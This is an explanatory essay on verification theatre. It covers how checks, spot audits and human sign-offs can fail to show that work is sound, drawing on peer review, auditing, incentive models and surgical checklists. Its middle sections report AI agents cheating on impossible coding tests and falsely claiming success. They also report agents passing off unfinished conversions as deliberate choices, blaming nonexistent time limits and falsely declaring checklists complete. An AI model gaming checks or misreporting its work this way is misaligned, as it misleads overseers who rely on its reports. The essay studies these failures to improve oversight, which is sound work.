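A few unusually harsh or lenient graders explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance.

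Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same physicians' verdicts to measure an answer's quality. They also cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies had 75.3% concordance overall but 48% for borderline cases of atypia (abnormal cells).

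When a health question lacked context or was worded ambiguously, the odds that physicians would disagree more than doubled. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good answer should make that clear. Supplying the missing context might reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variation.

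An agreement rate also depends heavily on how many of the cases are easy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the outcomes for the 882 papers that two NeurIPS committees reviewed in 2021.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| One accepted and the other rejected | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 462 |
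| Authors withdrew the paper after seeing the reviews | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, but one committee would have rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted. The second figure is higher because most papers were rejected by both. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. The smaller 2014 experiment gave similar results, with conflicting decisions on 43 of 166 papers.

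### What a split vote shows

Disagreement among experts does not by itself show that there is no right answer. The NeurIPS organisers asked the people who had overseen the reviews to look at the other committee's reviews, and got feedback on 99 of the disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee was right.

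Some of these disputes had a right answer, because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. But where both committees agreed on the strengths and weaknesses of a paper near the cut-off, there may be no further fact about whether it deserved a place. The 23% counts both kinds of dispute equally, so it doesn't show how many came from missed problems and how many had no right answer.

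Agreement is just as ambiguous. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much reviewers' opinions had in common, with a simple model:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. The shared half, which Cortes and Lawrence call objective, would also include any prejudice common to all the reviewers. They similarly note that two committees that picked papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

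People can sometimes agree on how good an argument is even when nobody can check its conclusion. Anthropic describes LMCA, a set of 1,461 arguments on topics such as decision theory and the risks of advanced AI, where the final answers are hard to verify. Raters judge each argument's strength and correctness instead of deciding which position is true. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, LMCA estimates that the best achievable correlation with the expert ratings is about 0.85, based on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. That is high for philosophy, but a single researcher rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score mostly shows that a model agrees with that researcher.

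### When the expert labels need correcting

If experts make mistakes, a grader more accurate than they are will disagree with them more often than one that copies their mistakes. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build an answer key for AI-written research reports.

Researchers recruited specialists with PhD-level expertise to label claims as supported or unsupported by the scientific literature. Each specialist proposed research questions in an area where they had published, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers planted an error in four out of five of these, for example by attributing a finding to the wrong paper or reversing cause and effect. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

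The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%, because only a fifth of the claims were sound. Even if the specialists had got every sound claim wrong, about half of their mistakes would still have been on faulty ones. These questions all had answers, but qualified people working alone often missed them.

The proposed remedy, audit-then-score, treats the expert labels as a first draft. An AI checker reviews the same claims and must submit evidence and a written argument wherever it disagrees with a label. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares that argument with the reasons recorded for the current label and changes the label only if the new argument is stronger. The checker then receives its score against the corrected labels, and a stronger checker can start another round.

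After three rounds of auditing, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The three audits together took 34.5% of the expert time, and the original labelling took the rest. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change of role from labeller to auditor. A labeller starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

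The specialists used their own judgment rather than just deferring to the checker. In a breakdown of the hidden claims, they corrected themselves after seeing a correct verdict from the checker in 22.4% of cases, kept their own correct verdict against a wrong one in 13.3%, and were misled by the checker in only 2.8%. In another 11.2%, both were wrong, and the error remained because an audit begins only when the expert and the checker disagree.

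Old answer keys can contain the same kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues examined their checker's apparent errors on SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims, and found that many were problems with the labels. Accounting for these raised the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%.

Audit-then-score deals well with expense and carelessness, but it needs something outside the argument to settle it. Here that was the published literature, and the researchers could tell that the labels were improving only because they had planted claims with known answers. Nobody can plant a board recommendation that is already known to be right and also resembles the hard decisions on which boards want advice.

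### A two-page memo on free buses

Suppose a city's transport director asks an agent for a two-page memo on whether to make the buses free. The memo must cover the background, options and costs, make a recommendation, cite at least six sources and quote two residents from a public consultation. A program or a careful assistant can check much of this.

| Part of the memo | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
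|---|---|---|
| Quotations | The words match the consultation record | Whether the two residents were typical |
| Figures | They match the city's accounts, and the sums are right | Whether they are the figures that matter |
| Sources | They exist and support the sentences that cite them | Whether better sources contradict them |
| Length | It fits on two pages | Whether the important points got the space |
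| Required sections | All four are there | Whether anything in them is worth reading |

Now suppose the memo gets full marks. It opens with an accurate figure from a small town, where the number of passengers rose by half after fares ended. The cost appears on the second page and is also accurate. Both quotations are word for word, but both come from residents who want free buses, while most people in the consultation asked for more frequent ones. The memo never mentions that the city is short of drivers or that its buses are already full at rush hour. It recommends with great confidence that the city end fares in January. If the director follows this advice, the city will lose its fare income and leave more people standing at bus stops.

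The faults are in the emphasis, the omissions, the tone and the recommendation, and they are hard to check for different reasons. Good editors disagree about emphasis. The right tone depends on how the director reads memos, and nobody included that in the request. The city can't judge the recommendation until later, and even then it won't know what would have happened if it had kept the fares.

Adding "discuss the number of drivers" to the requirements would let the director catch this omission next time, but another memo will leave out something else, and experts do not reliably notice the same gaps. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the criticisms that the first had raised. A checklist written by one expert would probably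 miss much of what another would have included.

The checks also can't test whether the recommendation is right. If someone rewrote the last paragraph, at the same length, to advise against free buses because of the cost on page two, the quotations, figures, sources, page count and sections would stay the same. Both versions would get full marks while giving opposite advice. By Zhu and Chang's definition, evidence that is identical for both versions is not sufficient to show that either recommendation is right.

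The same checks are much more useful when the memo fails them. If a resident never said the words the memo quotes, the director has good reason to send it back, whatever it recommends.

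## How does demanding proof produce verification theatre?

The checks on the bus memo become verification theatre when the director treats full marks as a sign that the recommendation is sound. This can happen without anyone cheating, and it happened long before people delegated work to AI agents.

### Auditing as ritual

The accounting professor Michael Power described the pattern in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). From the early 1980s, Britain and North America added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to the familiar financial ones. According to LSE, Power's university, auditing had historically been a neutral way of gathering and presenting evidence but was becoming a way of governing organisations.

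Shortly before the book came out, Power wrote in *Times Higher Education* about "rituals of compliance" in universities. Everyone knew about the games, but they had to play because the results often had economic consequences. Power accepted that there were bad teachers and badly run businesses, and that the public could reasonably ask how institutions spent its money. But he thought it was a mistake to believe that ever more evaluation would produce excellence, when nobody had costed the extra checking or examined whether services improved.

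In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses the criticism that the book "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that it studied places where auditing had already become a ritual. Such cases show that this happens, but not how often. Critics also said that the book concentrated on the UK and had no theory of what keeps these effects going, though economics already offered part of one.

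### Effort goes where the reward is

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A flat wage can therefore work better than a bonus, even when the employer measures the rewarded tasks perfectly.

Suppose a writer has ten hours to prepare a memo and can spend each hour either finding two citations or working out the argument. For simplicity, assume the memo's value to its reader is the number of hours spent on the argument multiplied by the number spent on citations, so the memo is worthless if either number is zero.

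| Pay | Hours on argument | Hours on citations | Citations | Bonus | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 5 | 5 | 10 | £0 | 25 |
| Flat fee plus £10 per citation | 0 | 10 | 20 | £200 | 0 |

With a flat fee, the writer earns the same however they divide their hours between the argument and the citations, so they may as well choose the split that is best for the reader. With the bonus, every hour moved from the argument to the citations earns them another £20. The number of citations doubles and the memo becomes worthless. Counting the citations more carefully would not help, because the count is already correct.

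A real writer would probably not go this far, if only to protect their reputation. The example also assumes that the writer will work ten hours for a flat fee. If the writer would otherwise do no work, a bonus for part of the job might still help.

Something similar can happen to a whole organisation. A case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, summarises Power's later work on risk management around the financial crisis. Firms needed risk systems that an auditor could inspect, and risks that were easy to audit got more attention than difficult and complex ones. (The REF replaced the research assessment whose paperwork Power had complained about in *Times Higher Education*.)

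Developers train AI agents by rewarding outputs that score well. If the score covers only the part of a job that is easy to check, training could push an agent in the same direction as the writer.

### When there is too much to check

A check can also lose its value because the people doing it run out of time. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this for scientific conferences, where AI has made papers easier to write without giving reviewers more hours. The model applies equally well to a manager with too many memos.

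It starts with verification pressure, which compares the checking that needs doing with the capacity to do it:

pressure = (claims arriving × cost of checking one) ÷ checking capacity

The model measures the effort needed for a decisive check, so an hour of checking that is only half decisive counts as two hours. This is why a long mathematical proof can be easier to verify, in this sense, than a quick simulation that may not resemble the real world.

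Suppose agents send a manager 40 memos a week, each memo takes an hour to read carefully, and the manager has ten hours. The pressure, which is the hours needed divided by the hours available, is 4. When pressure is 1 or less, the manager can check everything. Above that, the share checked is 1 divided by the pressure, so this manager checks 25% of the memos.

For the rest, the manager has to rely on what You and colleagues call proxies, such as polished writing, a technical appearance or a completed checklist. How much damage this does depends on the noise ratio, which is the variance of the errors in these surface judgements divided by the variance of the work's real quality. The correlation between the scores and real quality is then:

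correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − share checked)² × noise ratio)

With a noise ratio of 1, the errors vary as much as real quality does. The unchecked share is 0.75, and its square is 0.5625, so the correlation is 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.5625), or 0.8.

To raise the correlation to 0.9, the manager would have to check about 52% of the memos, which takes twice as long. The noise ratio can also rise, either because agents get better at polish or because the memos become so similar in quality that small errors decide their ranking. At a noise ratio of 4, the same ten hours of checking give a correlation of only about 0.55, and the manager would have to check 76% of the memos to reach 0.9.

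You et al. describe reviewers who either verify a paper or judge it by proxies, but the formula in their model gives every paper a blend of the two. If the manager reads a quarter of the memos closely and judges the others entirely on appearance, the same assumptions give a correlation of about 0.76 instead of 0.8, which doesn't change the general conclusion.

The second half of the model concerns the people who produce the work. An author divides one unit of effort between making the work true and making it look good, and chooses the honest share, e, that maximises:

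f(e) + (1 − share checked) × γ × (1 − e)

Here f(e) is the return on honest effort, which rises more slowly as effort increases, and γ (gamma) is how well appearance pays when nobody checks. Honest effort falls to zero when

(1 − share checked) × γ ≥ f′(0)

where f′(0) is the return on the first small amount of honest effort. In words, the author gives up on honest work when even the first bit of it pays no better than polish.

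Suppose f(e) is e − e²/2, so that f′(0) is 1, and γ is 1.5. At a pressure of 4, polish returns 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, which exceeds f′(0), so the author puts no effort into being right. If the manager finds enough time to halve the pressure to 2, polish returns 0.75 and a quarter of the author's effort becomes honest. With these numbers, honest effort rises above zero once pressure falls below 3.

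The noise ratio does not appear in this condition, so authors may have good reason to stop trying while scores still track quality fairly well. You and colleagues warn against treating a conference's prestige as a sign of health. But the two halves of the model are not connected. The correlation formula takes the quality of the work as given even when honest effort reaches zero, so the model cannot show what happens to the scores after that.

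You et al. acknowledge other simplifications. Their model treats quality as a single number, fixes checking capacity, and assigns checks at random, although real committees focus on the papers that seem to need checking. They suggest ways to measure pressure and noise at real conferences but have not yet done so. The model also assumes that errors in surface judgements are unrelated to quality. This seems doubtful, because people with weak work have more to gain from polishing it, and if so, the true correlation could be lower.

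A proof requirement can itself become a proxy. You et al. cite a NeurIPS 2024 experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors check their papers against the conference's checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could game the assistant by making up justifications. A paragraph of justification mostly shows that someone can write one, so it adds less evidence than a test that runs and leaves a log can.

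### Proof that nobody can honestly give

Sometimes people demand proof that cannot exist. AI companies do this deliberately when they give models impossible coding tasks. The only honest result on such a task is a report of failure, so any pass is false.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results from the companies' own publications. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they do not show which model is more honest. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time, even when clearly instructed not to. All three models now have successors.

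An agent required to prove that its advice to a board is correct is in a similar position. It could report that no such proof exists, or it could attach the output of a spelling check and declare the work verified. We can't infer from coding tests how often an agent would do the second, but in those tests, agents required to produce a pass often do so even when they should report that no legitimate pass is possible.

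The number of empty passes also depends on how widely people apply the rule. Suppose an agent fakes a pass on 45% of the jobs where real proof is required but impossible. If 10 of its 100 jobs are like this, the employer receives four or five empty passes. If the employer extends the rule to judgement work, raising the number of such jobs to 50, the employer receives 22 or 23 empty passes, although the agent is no less honest.

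### Work made to look finished

An agent could meet most demands for proof, but parts of the work are hard, and the reader would struggle to tell if they were missing. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes many such cases. They come mainly from his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long, difficult jobs that agents did unsupervised.

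In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program work on one task while it waits for another. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the agent presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

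The test results were real and reproducible, but they were no evidence of the conversion, because an agent that had done nothing would have produced the same results.

Greenblatt tried to fix the broader problem of unfinished work by adding requirements. Opus 4.5 often ignored a written instruction to work thoroughly. An exit checklist helped somewhat, and making the agent have a second AI review its work helped more. But when the reviewer found something missing, the agent sometimes blamed time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt also installed a script that kept the agent from stopping until it declared the task and the whole checklist complete, and the agent sometimes declared this falsely.

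With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too much time on steps that achieved nothing. A shorter checklist with separate reviews worked better, but after reading the agents' write-ups, the reviewers often believed that more had been done than really had. Runs in which the agent cheated tended to accomplish less but look better.

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and does not think the agents were deliberately sabotaging the work. He guesses, from outside the company, that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded them for skipping the parts where failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. If he is right, this is the same problem as the writer's, with a training score in place of the bonus.

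He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would have almost disappeared. These forecasts are for work that is about as hard to check as his own, and as demanding for future models as his was for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist in the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and tests don't help.

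This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt notes that his way of using the models probably brings out the problem more than ordinary use does. Some people told him it was milder in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on nearly everything it could measure, though Greenblatt doubted the measurements covered work like his. A reader replied to the post with more examples from AI Village, a project that gives groups of agents public tasks. In a hacking challenge there, agents had simply set tasks to "completed".

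Later experiments, including OverclaimBench's file reviews and the tests with simulated robot arms, found that models newer than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also make false claims. But those experiments used different tasks, so they do not establish whether Greenblatt's forecasts are correct.

### Signatures that cannot stop anything

When no automatic check is adequate, organisations often ask a person to sign off the work. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

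A signature is weak evidence if the work would have gone ahead without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses the term "compliance theater" for a control that matches the wording of a policy but does not reduce the risk named in it. Jarmak takes four conditions for effective oversight from an earlier academic framework. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, must see the relevant evidence in time, must be free to decide without being forced towards approval, and must intend to look for the risk. The conditions are sensible, but the framework has no empirical validation.

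Two of Jarmak's own systems failed this kind of examination, though either would have looked like a safeguard to someone reading its description. One held proposed actions in a queue until a person approved them, but scripts could bypass the queue when certain components were missing. The other was supposed to prevent an agent from changing any code until it had reproduced the bug, but it blocked nothing when a program it depended on was not installed.

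Green (2021) compared 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people work with computers, and found that people were generally unable to perform the functions the policies gave them. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval.

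Seeing an AI's answer can change the reviewer's own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when shown an AI's wrong answer. A doctor who has seen the AI's answer may sincerely agree with it, so their signature is less independent evidence than it seems.

Green's conclusion does not apply equally to every reviewer. As Jarmak points out, a code reviewer can often inspect the exact change, run the tests and delay the release. An official with a risk score and a queue of benefit claims may have no comparable way to check whether the score is right.

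It is hard to say how often reviewers sign off on AI work without really checking it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. Researchers repeatedly warn that careful review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads too smoothly, but they have rarely measured how often reviewers in real deployments override the AI. Even that figure would be ambiguous, since a reviewer who never rejects anything may be receiving excellent work or may not be reading it.

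### A test for theatre

Two questions expose most verification theatre. Could defective work fail this check? Would a failure change what happens next?

A check needs a yes to both, because its protection depends on the two together:

share of defective work stopped = share that fails the check × share of those failures that someone acts on

However accurate a check is, it stops defective work only when people act on the failures it finds. If a check detects 90% of defective work but people act on only one failure in ten, it stops 9%.

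| Check | Could defective work fail it? | Would a failure change what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| A word count on the board recommendation | Only if the defect is its length | Yes, if the agent has to revise it |
| Old tests that never reach the new code | Not because of any defect in the new code | Yes, if the agent has to fix the failure |
| A declaration that the checklist is complete | No, the agent can write it anyway | Yes, the agent has to keep working without it |
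| A manager's approval after the change goes live | Yes, if the manager examines the change | No, unless the manager can still reverse it |
| A login test with an accented password | Yes, it fails without the fix | Yes, if the release waits for it |

Giving the check some defective work answers the first question. Reversing the bus memo's recommendation did not change the memo's marks, but altering a few words in one of its quotations should. A check can therefore be theatre for one claim, such as the recommendation, and still provide real evidence for another, such as the accuracy of a quotation.

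To answer the second question, someone has to make the check fail on purpose and see whether the work goes ahead. Jarmak recommends doing this in a contained environment, so that a broken safeguard does no real damage. The tester should reject an action, let a request time out, remove software the check needs, and try to reach the same result by another route. The team should also decide beforehand what outcome would mean the safeguard had failed.

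A weak check, such as one that catches only one in a hundred defective jobs, can still get a yes to both questions if someone acts on the failures. The questions only rule out checks that cannot help at all. The odds calculation gives a better idea of how much the others help.

### Does a weak check still deter carelessness?

A manager might accept all of this and still want proof for every job, arguing that people take more care when they expect someone to check. This argument has some merit. Some checks that look trivial, such as searching for missing sections or comparing quotations with their source, do catch careless work, so they pass the first question and are worth keeping.

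It is harder to argue that a check deters carelessness if careless work nearly always passes it. A shortcut stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty in hours, exceeds the time saved. Suppose a writer can save half an hour by not reading the responses to a public consultation, but has to do ten hours of extra work if caught. If every memo gets a weak check that catches the shortcut 2% of the time, the writer loses an average of 0.2 hours per memo to the penalty, so the shortcut still saves time. If one memo in ten, chosen at random, gets a careful audit that catches the shortcut 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.9 hours, which is more than the shortcut saves.

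You et al. propose audits of this kind for scientific papers. A conference would rerun the code or check the proof for a random sample of accepted papers, and authors would know in advance that theirs might be chosen. Even a low audit rate should make it riskier to submit results that cannot survive scrutiny. This prediction is based on incentives, and they have not tested it at a conference.

It is also less clear that audits deter AI agents. A person who gets caught usually remembers it, but an agent may start its next job with no record of the last one, unless someone changes its instructions or training. Greenblatt's checklist improved the agents' work somewhat, so telling an agent about a check can help. The compulsory declaration worked less reliably, because the agent could satisfy it by writing a sentence, even if it hadn't finished the job.

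## What does a check that proves little cost?

A check that proves little can do far more harm than wasting the time it takes to run. People trust the defective work it passes and may act on it, and someone redoes or throws away the sound work it fails. Any check also uses time that could have gone into a better one, and whoever has to pass it may change the work to suit it. For the memo on free buses, a false pass would harm passengers, while the other problems would waste the director's time and make the memos worse.

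### A pass on part of a document

Reviewers rarely have time to check every claim in a long report. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate the probability that a document is sound, given that it passed a check of a few randomly chosen claims. They call this probability the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP).

Suppose a defective report has n claims, of which f are false, and the reviewer checks b of them. The report passes if none of the b claims is false. The chance of that, q, is the number of ways to pick b claims from the true ones, divided by the number of ways to pick b from all of them:

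q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

Here C(n, b) means the number of ways to choose b things from n. If two of ten claims are false and five are checked, the first check misses the false claims with probability 8/10, the second with probability 7/9, and the next three with probabilities 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6. The product is 0.22, so a defective report passes about two times in nine.

Bayes' rule then gives the belief a pass should produce. If p is the probability that the report was sound before anyone checked it, and sound reports always pass, then:

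PVP = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

If p is 50%, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or 0.82. Now suppose the agent writes longer reports, but a defective report still has two false claims and the reviewer still checks five claims.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a defective report passes | Share of all reports that pass | PVP | Checks needed to keep PVP at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 61% | 0.82 | 5 |
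| 20 | 0.55 | 78% | 0.64 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.57 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.53 | 40 |

At 80 claims, a pass raises the probability that the report is sound from 50% to only 53%. But the pass rate has risen from 61% to 94%, so a manager who watches it would think the reports were improving.

The last column shows that the reviewer has to keep checking half of the claims. If half go unchecked, the reviewer has about a one in two chance of missing each false claim, and so misses both about one time in four, however long the report is.

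The model also gives a cost for misplaced confidence. Suppose a sound report is worth £1,000 to the company and a defective one costs it £3,000. Accepting a report then pays only if the probability that it is sound is at least 3,000 ÷ (1,000 + 3,000), or 0.75. Ten-claim reports that pass five checks earn the company about £270 each on average. Reports with 80 claims that pass the same five checks lose it about £870 each, so the company would do better to reject them all.

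These figures hold if the reviewer picks claims at random, never misjudges a claim, and never fails a sound report, and if every claim is equally important. If the reviewer misses one in five of the false claims they check, the PVP for a ten-claim report drops from 0.82 to just under 0.75, and accepting the report is no longer worthwhile.

The number of errors also matters. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims in each defective document false, the PVP fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 as documents grew from 10 to 80 claims. Spot checks are therefore weakest on long documents that are mostly right but contain a couple of serious mistakes.

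Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from a public set of labelled claims, and the results matched it closely. But they used the existing labels as the checks, so the test mainly confirms the arithmetic. They did not test the formula on AI-written reports or with human reviewers.

### What people check when they review an agent

People don't choose what to check at random. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of people reviewing an agent's trace, the record of its steps, explanations and screenshots. The agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

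In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not on the official website.

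The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with clickable citations, and a list of the task's requirements with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

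For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
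|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence, out of 7, when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they felt more confident than they did without the display.

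A study of twelve people can't establish much, though. The interval for speed includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The confidence result therefore compares 11 judgements with 11 others, some made by the same people. The apparent gain in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected with the old display.

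If the rise in confidence is real, the green ticks may explain it, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They ticked each requirement by hand whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it hadn't, so a participant who relied on a tick was relying on the agent's own claim.

Participants often checked things that were easy to settle, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. This violates the assumption that people choose what to check at random, and it means that errors in the parts they always skip are never caught.

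### Sound work rejected

A weak check can also waste a lot of effort on sound work. The lax check described earlier passes 95% of sound work and 90% of defective work. Out of 100 sound jobs and 100 defective ones, it rejects 5 sound jobs and 10 defective ones, so a third of the jobs it rejects are sound. The strict check, which passes only 10% of defective work, also rejects 5 sound jobs, but they are only one in 19 of its rejections.

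Each of those rejections wastes at least the time spent looking again. An agent told to fix a fault that isn't there may also change something that was right.

Frequent false failures also do slower harm, because they give people a reason to dismiss real ones. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied the safety work done before four major accidents. One was the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. The first three laboratory tests had found the well's cement unstable, and people blamed the tests.

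The rig's crew then ran pressure tests to see whether the cement was holding. The pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" in the equipment, changed the test, and read the new result as a pass. Rae and Alexander do not report a history of false alarms on the rig, but one would make that kind of excuse easier to believe.

### Time taken from better checks

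It is easy to underestimate the time lost to a ten-minute check that proves little, because people overlook what else they could have done in those ten minutes. Suppose a manager has time to check 40 claims in an 80-claim report, which gives a PVP of 0.80. A new rule makes the manager spend half of that time opening screenshots and confirming that the required sections exist, neither of which helps find false claims. The manager can now check only 20 claims, and the PVP falls to 0.64, so there is less reason to trust the report even though the file contains more proof.

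Safety researchers call this kind of effort clutter. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) define it as the part of safety work that takes time and attention without making anyone safer. They held three focus groups with experienced construction safety practitioners and visited 11 building sites. They argue that extra forms, overlapping meetings and duplicate reports compete with planning and checking the controls on the most dangerous jobs. They also cite earlier research which found that organisations can add safety tasks more easily than they can remove them.

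This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts and the researchers' observations on site. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that clutter directly causes serious injuries.

They also warn against scrapping all of these activities. Some have little value however people do them. Others would be useful if they were shorter, more relevant to the job or easier for workers to access, and an organisation that scrapped these could lose some real protection. The same applies to proof of completion. A test log that nobody can open may need a better link, but a screenshot that would look the same whether or not the work was done can be dropped.

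### Work reshaped to suit the check

Bańka and Chudziak's table also shows how an agent could pass more often without correcting anything. If the reviewer always checks five claims, an agent with two false claims in a ten-claim report can raise its chance of passing from 22% to 88% by adding 70 true claims. The added claims needn't be useful, and the reader has eight times as many claims to read.

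If people reward agents for passing spot checks on a fixed number of claims, longer reports will do better than short ones with the same number of mistakes, even if nobody intends this. Limiting length would help, and so would checking a fixed share of the claims instead.

### Surgical checklists

The downsides of weak checks are hard to measure in judgement work, but surgery has better data because hospitals around the world have adopted much the same required check and record how many patients die.

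The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, including confirming who the patient is and which operation they are having. The team goes through them before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

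Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. The data covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures.

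| Result, after adjustment for differences between patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have prevented some deaths, but it did not come close to halving the death rate. The hospitals themselves reported compliance of 98% or more in every reporting period after June 2010, so anyone who judged the policy by those figures would have called it a success.

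Urbach and colleagues offer several explanations. Ontario did not require team training, and staff may not have followed the checklist properly. In the earlier studies, staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Both studies compared hospitals with their own past, so other changes could have affected either result.

Doctors who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada criticised the Ontario study's method and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice.

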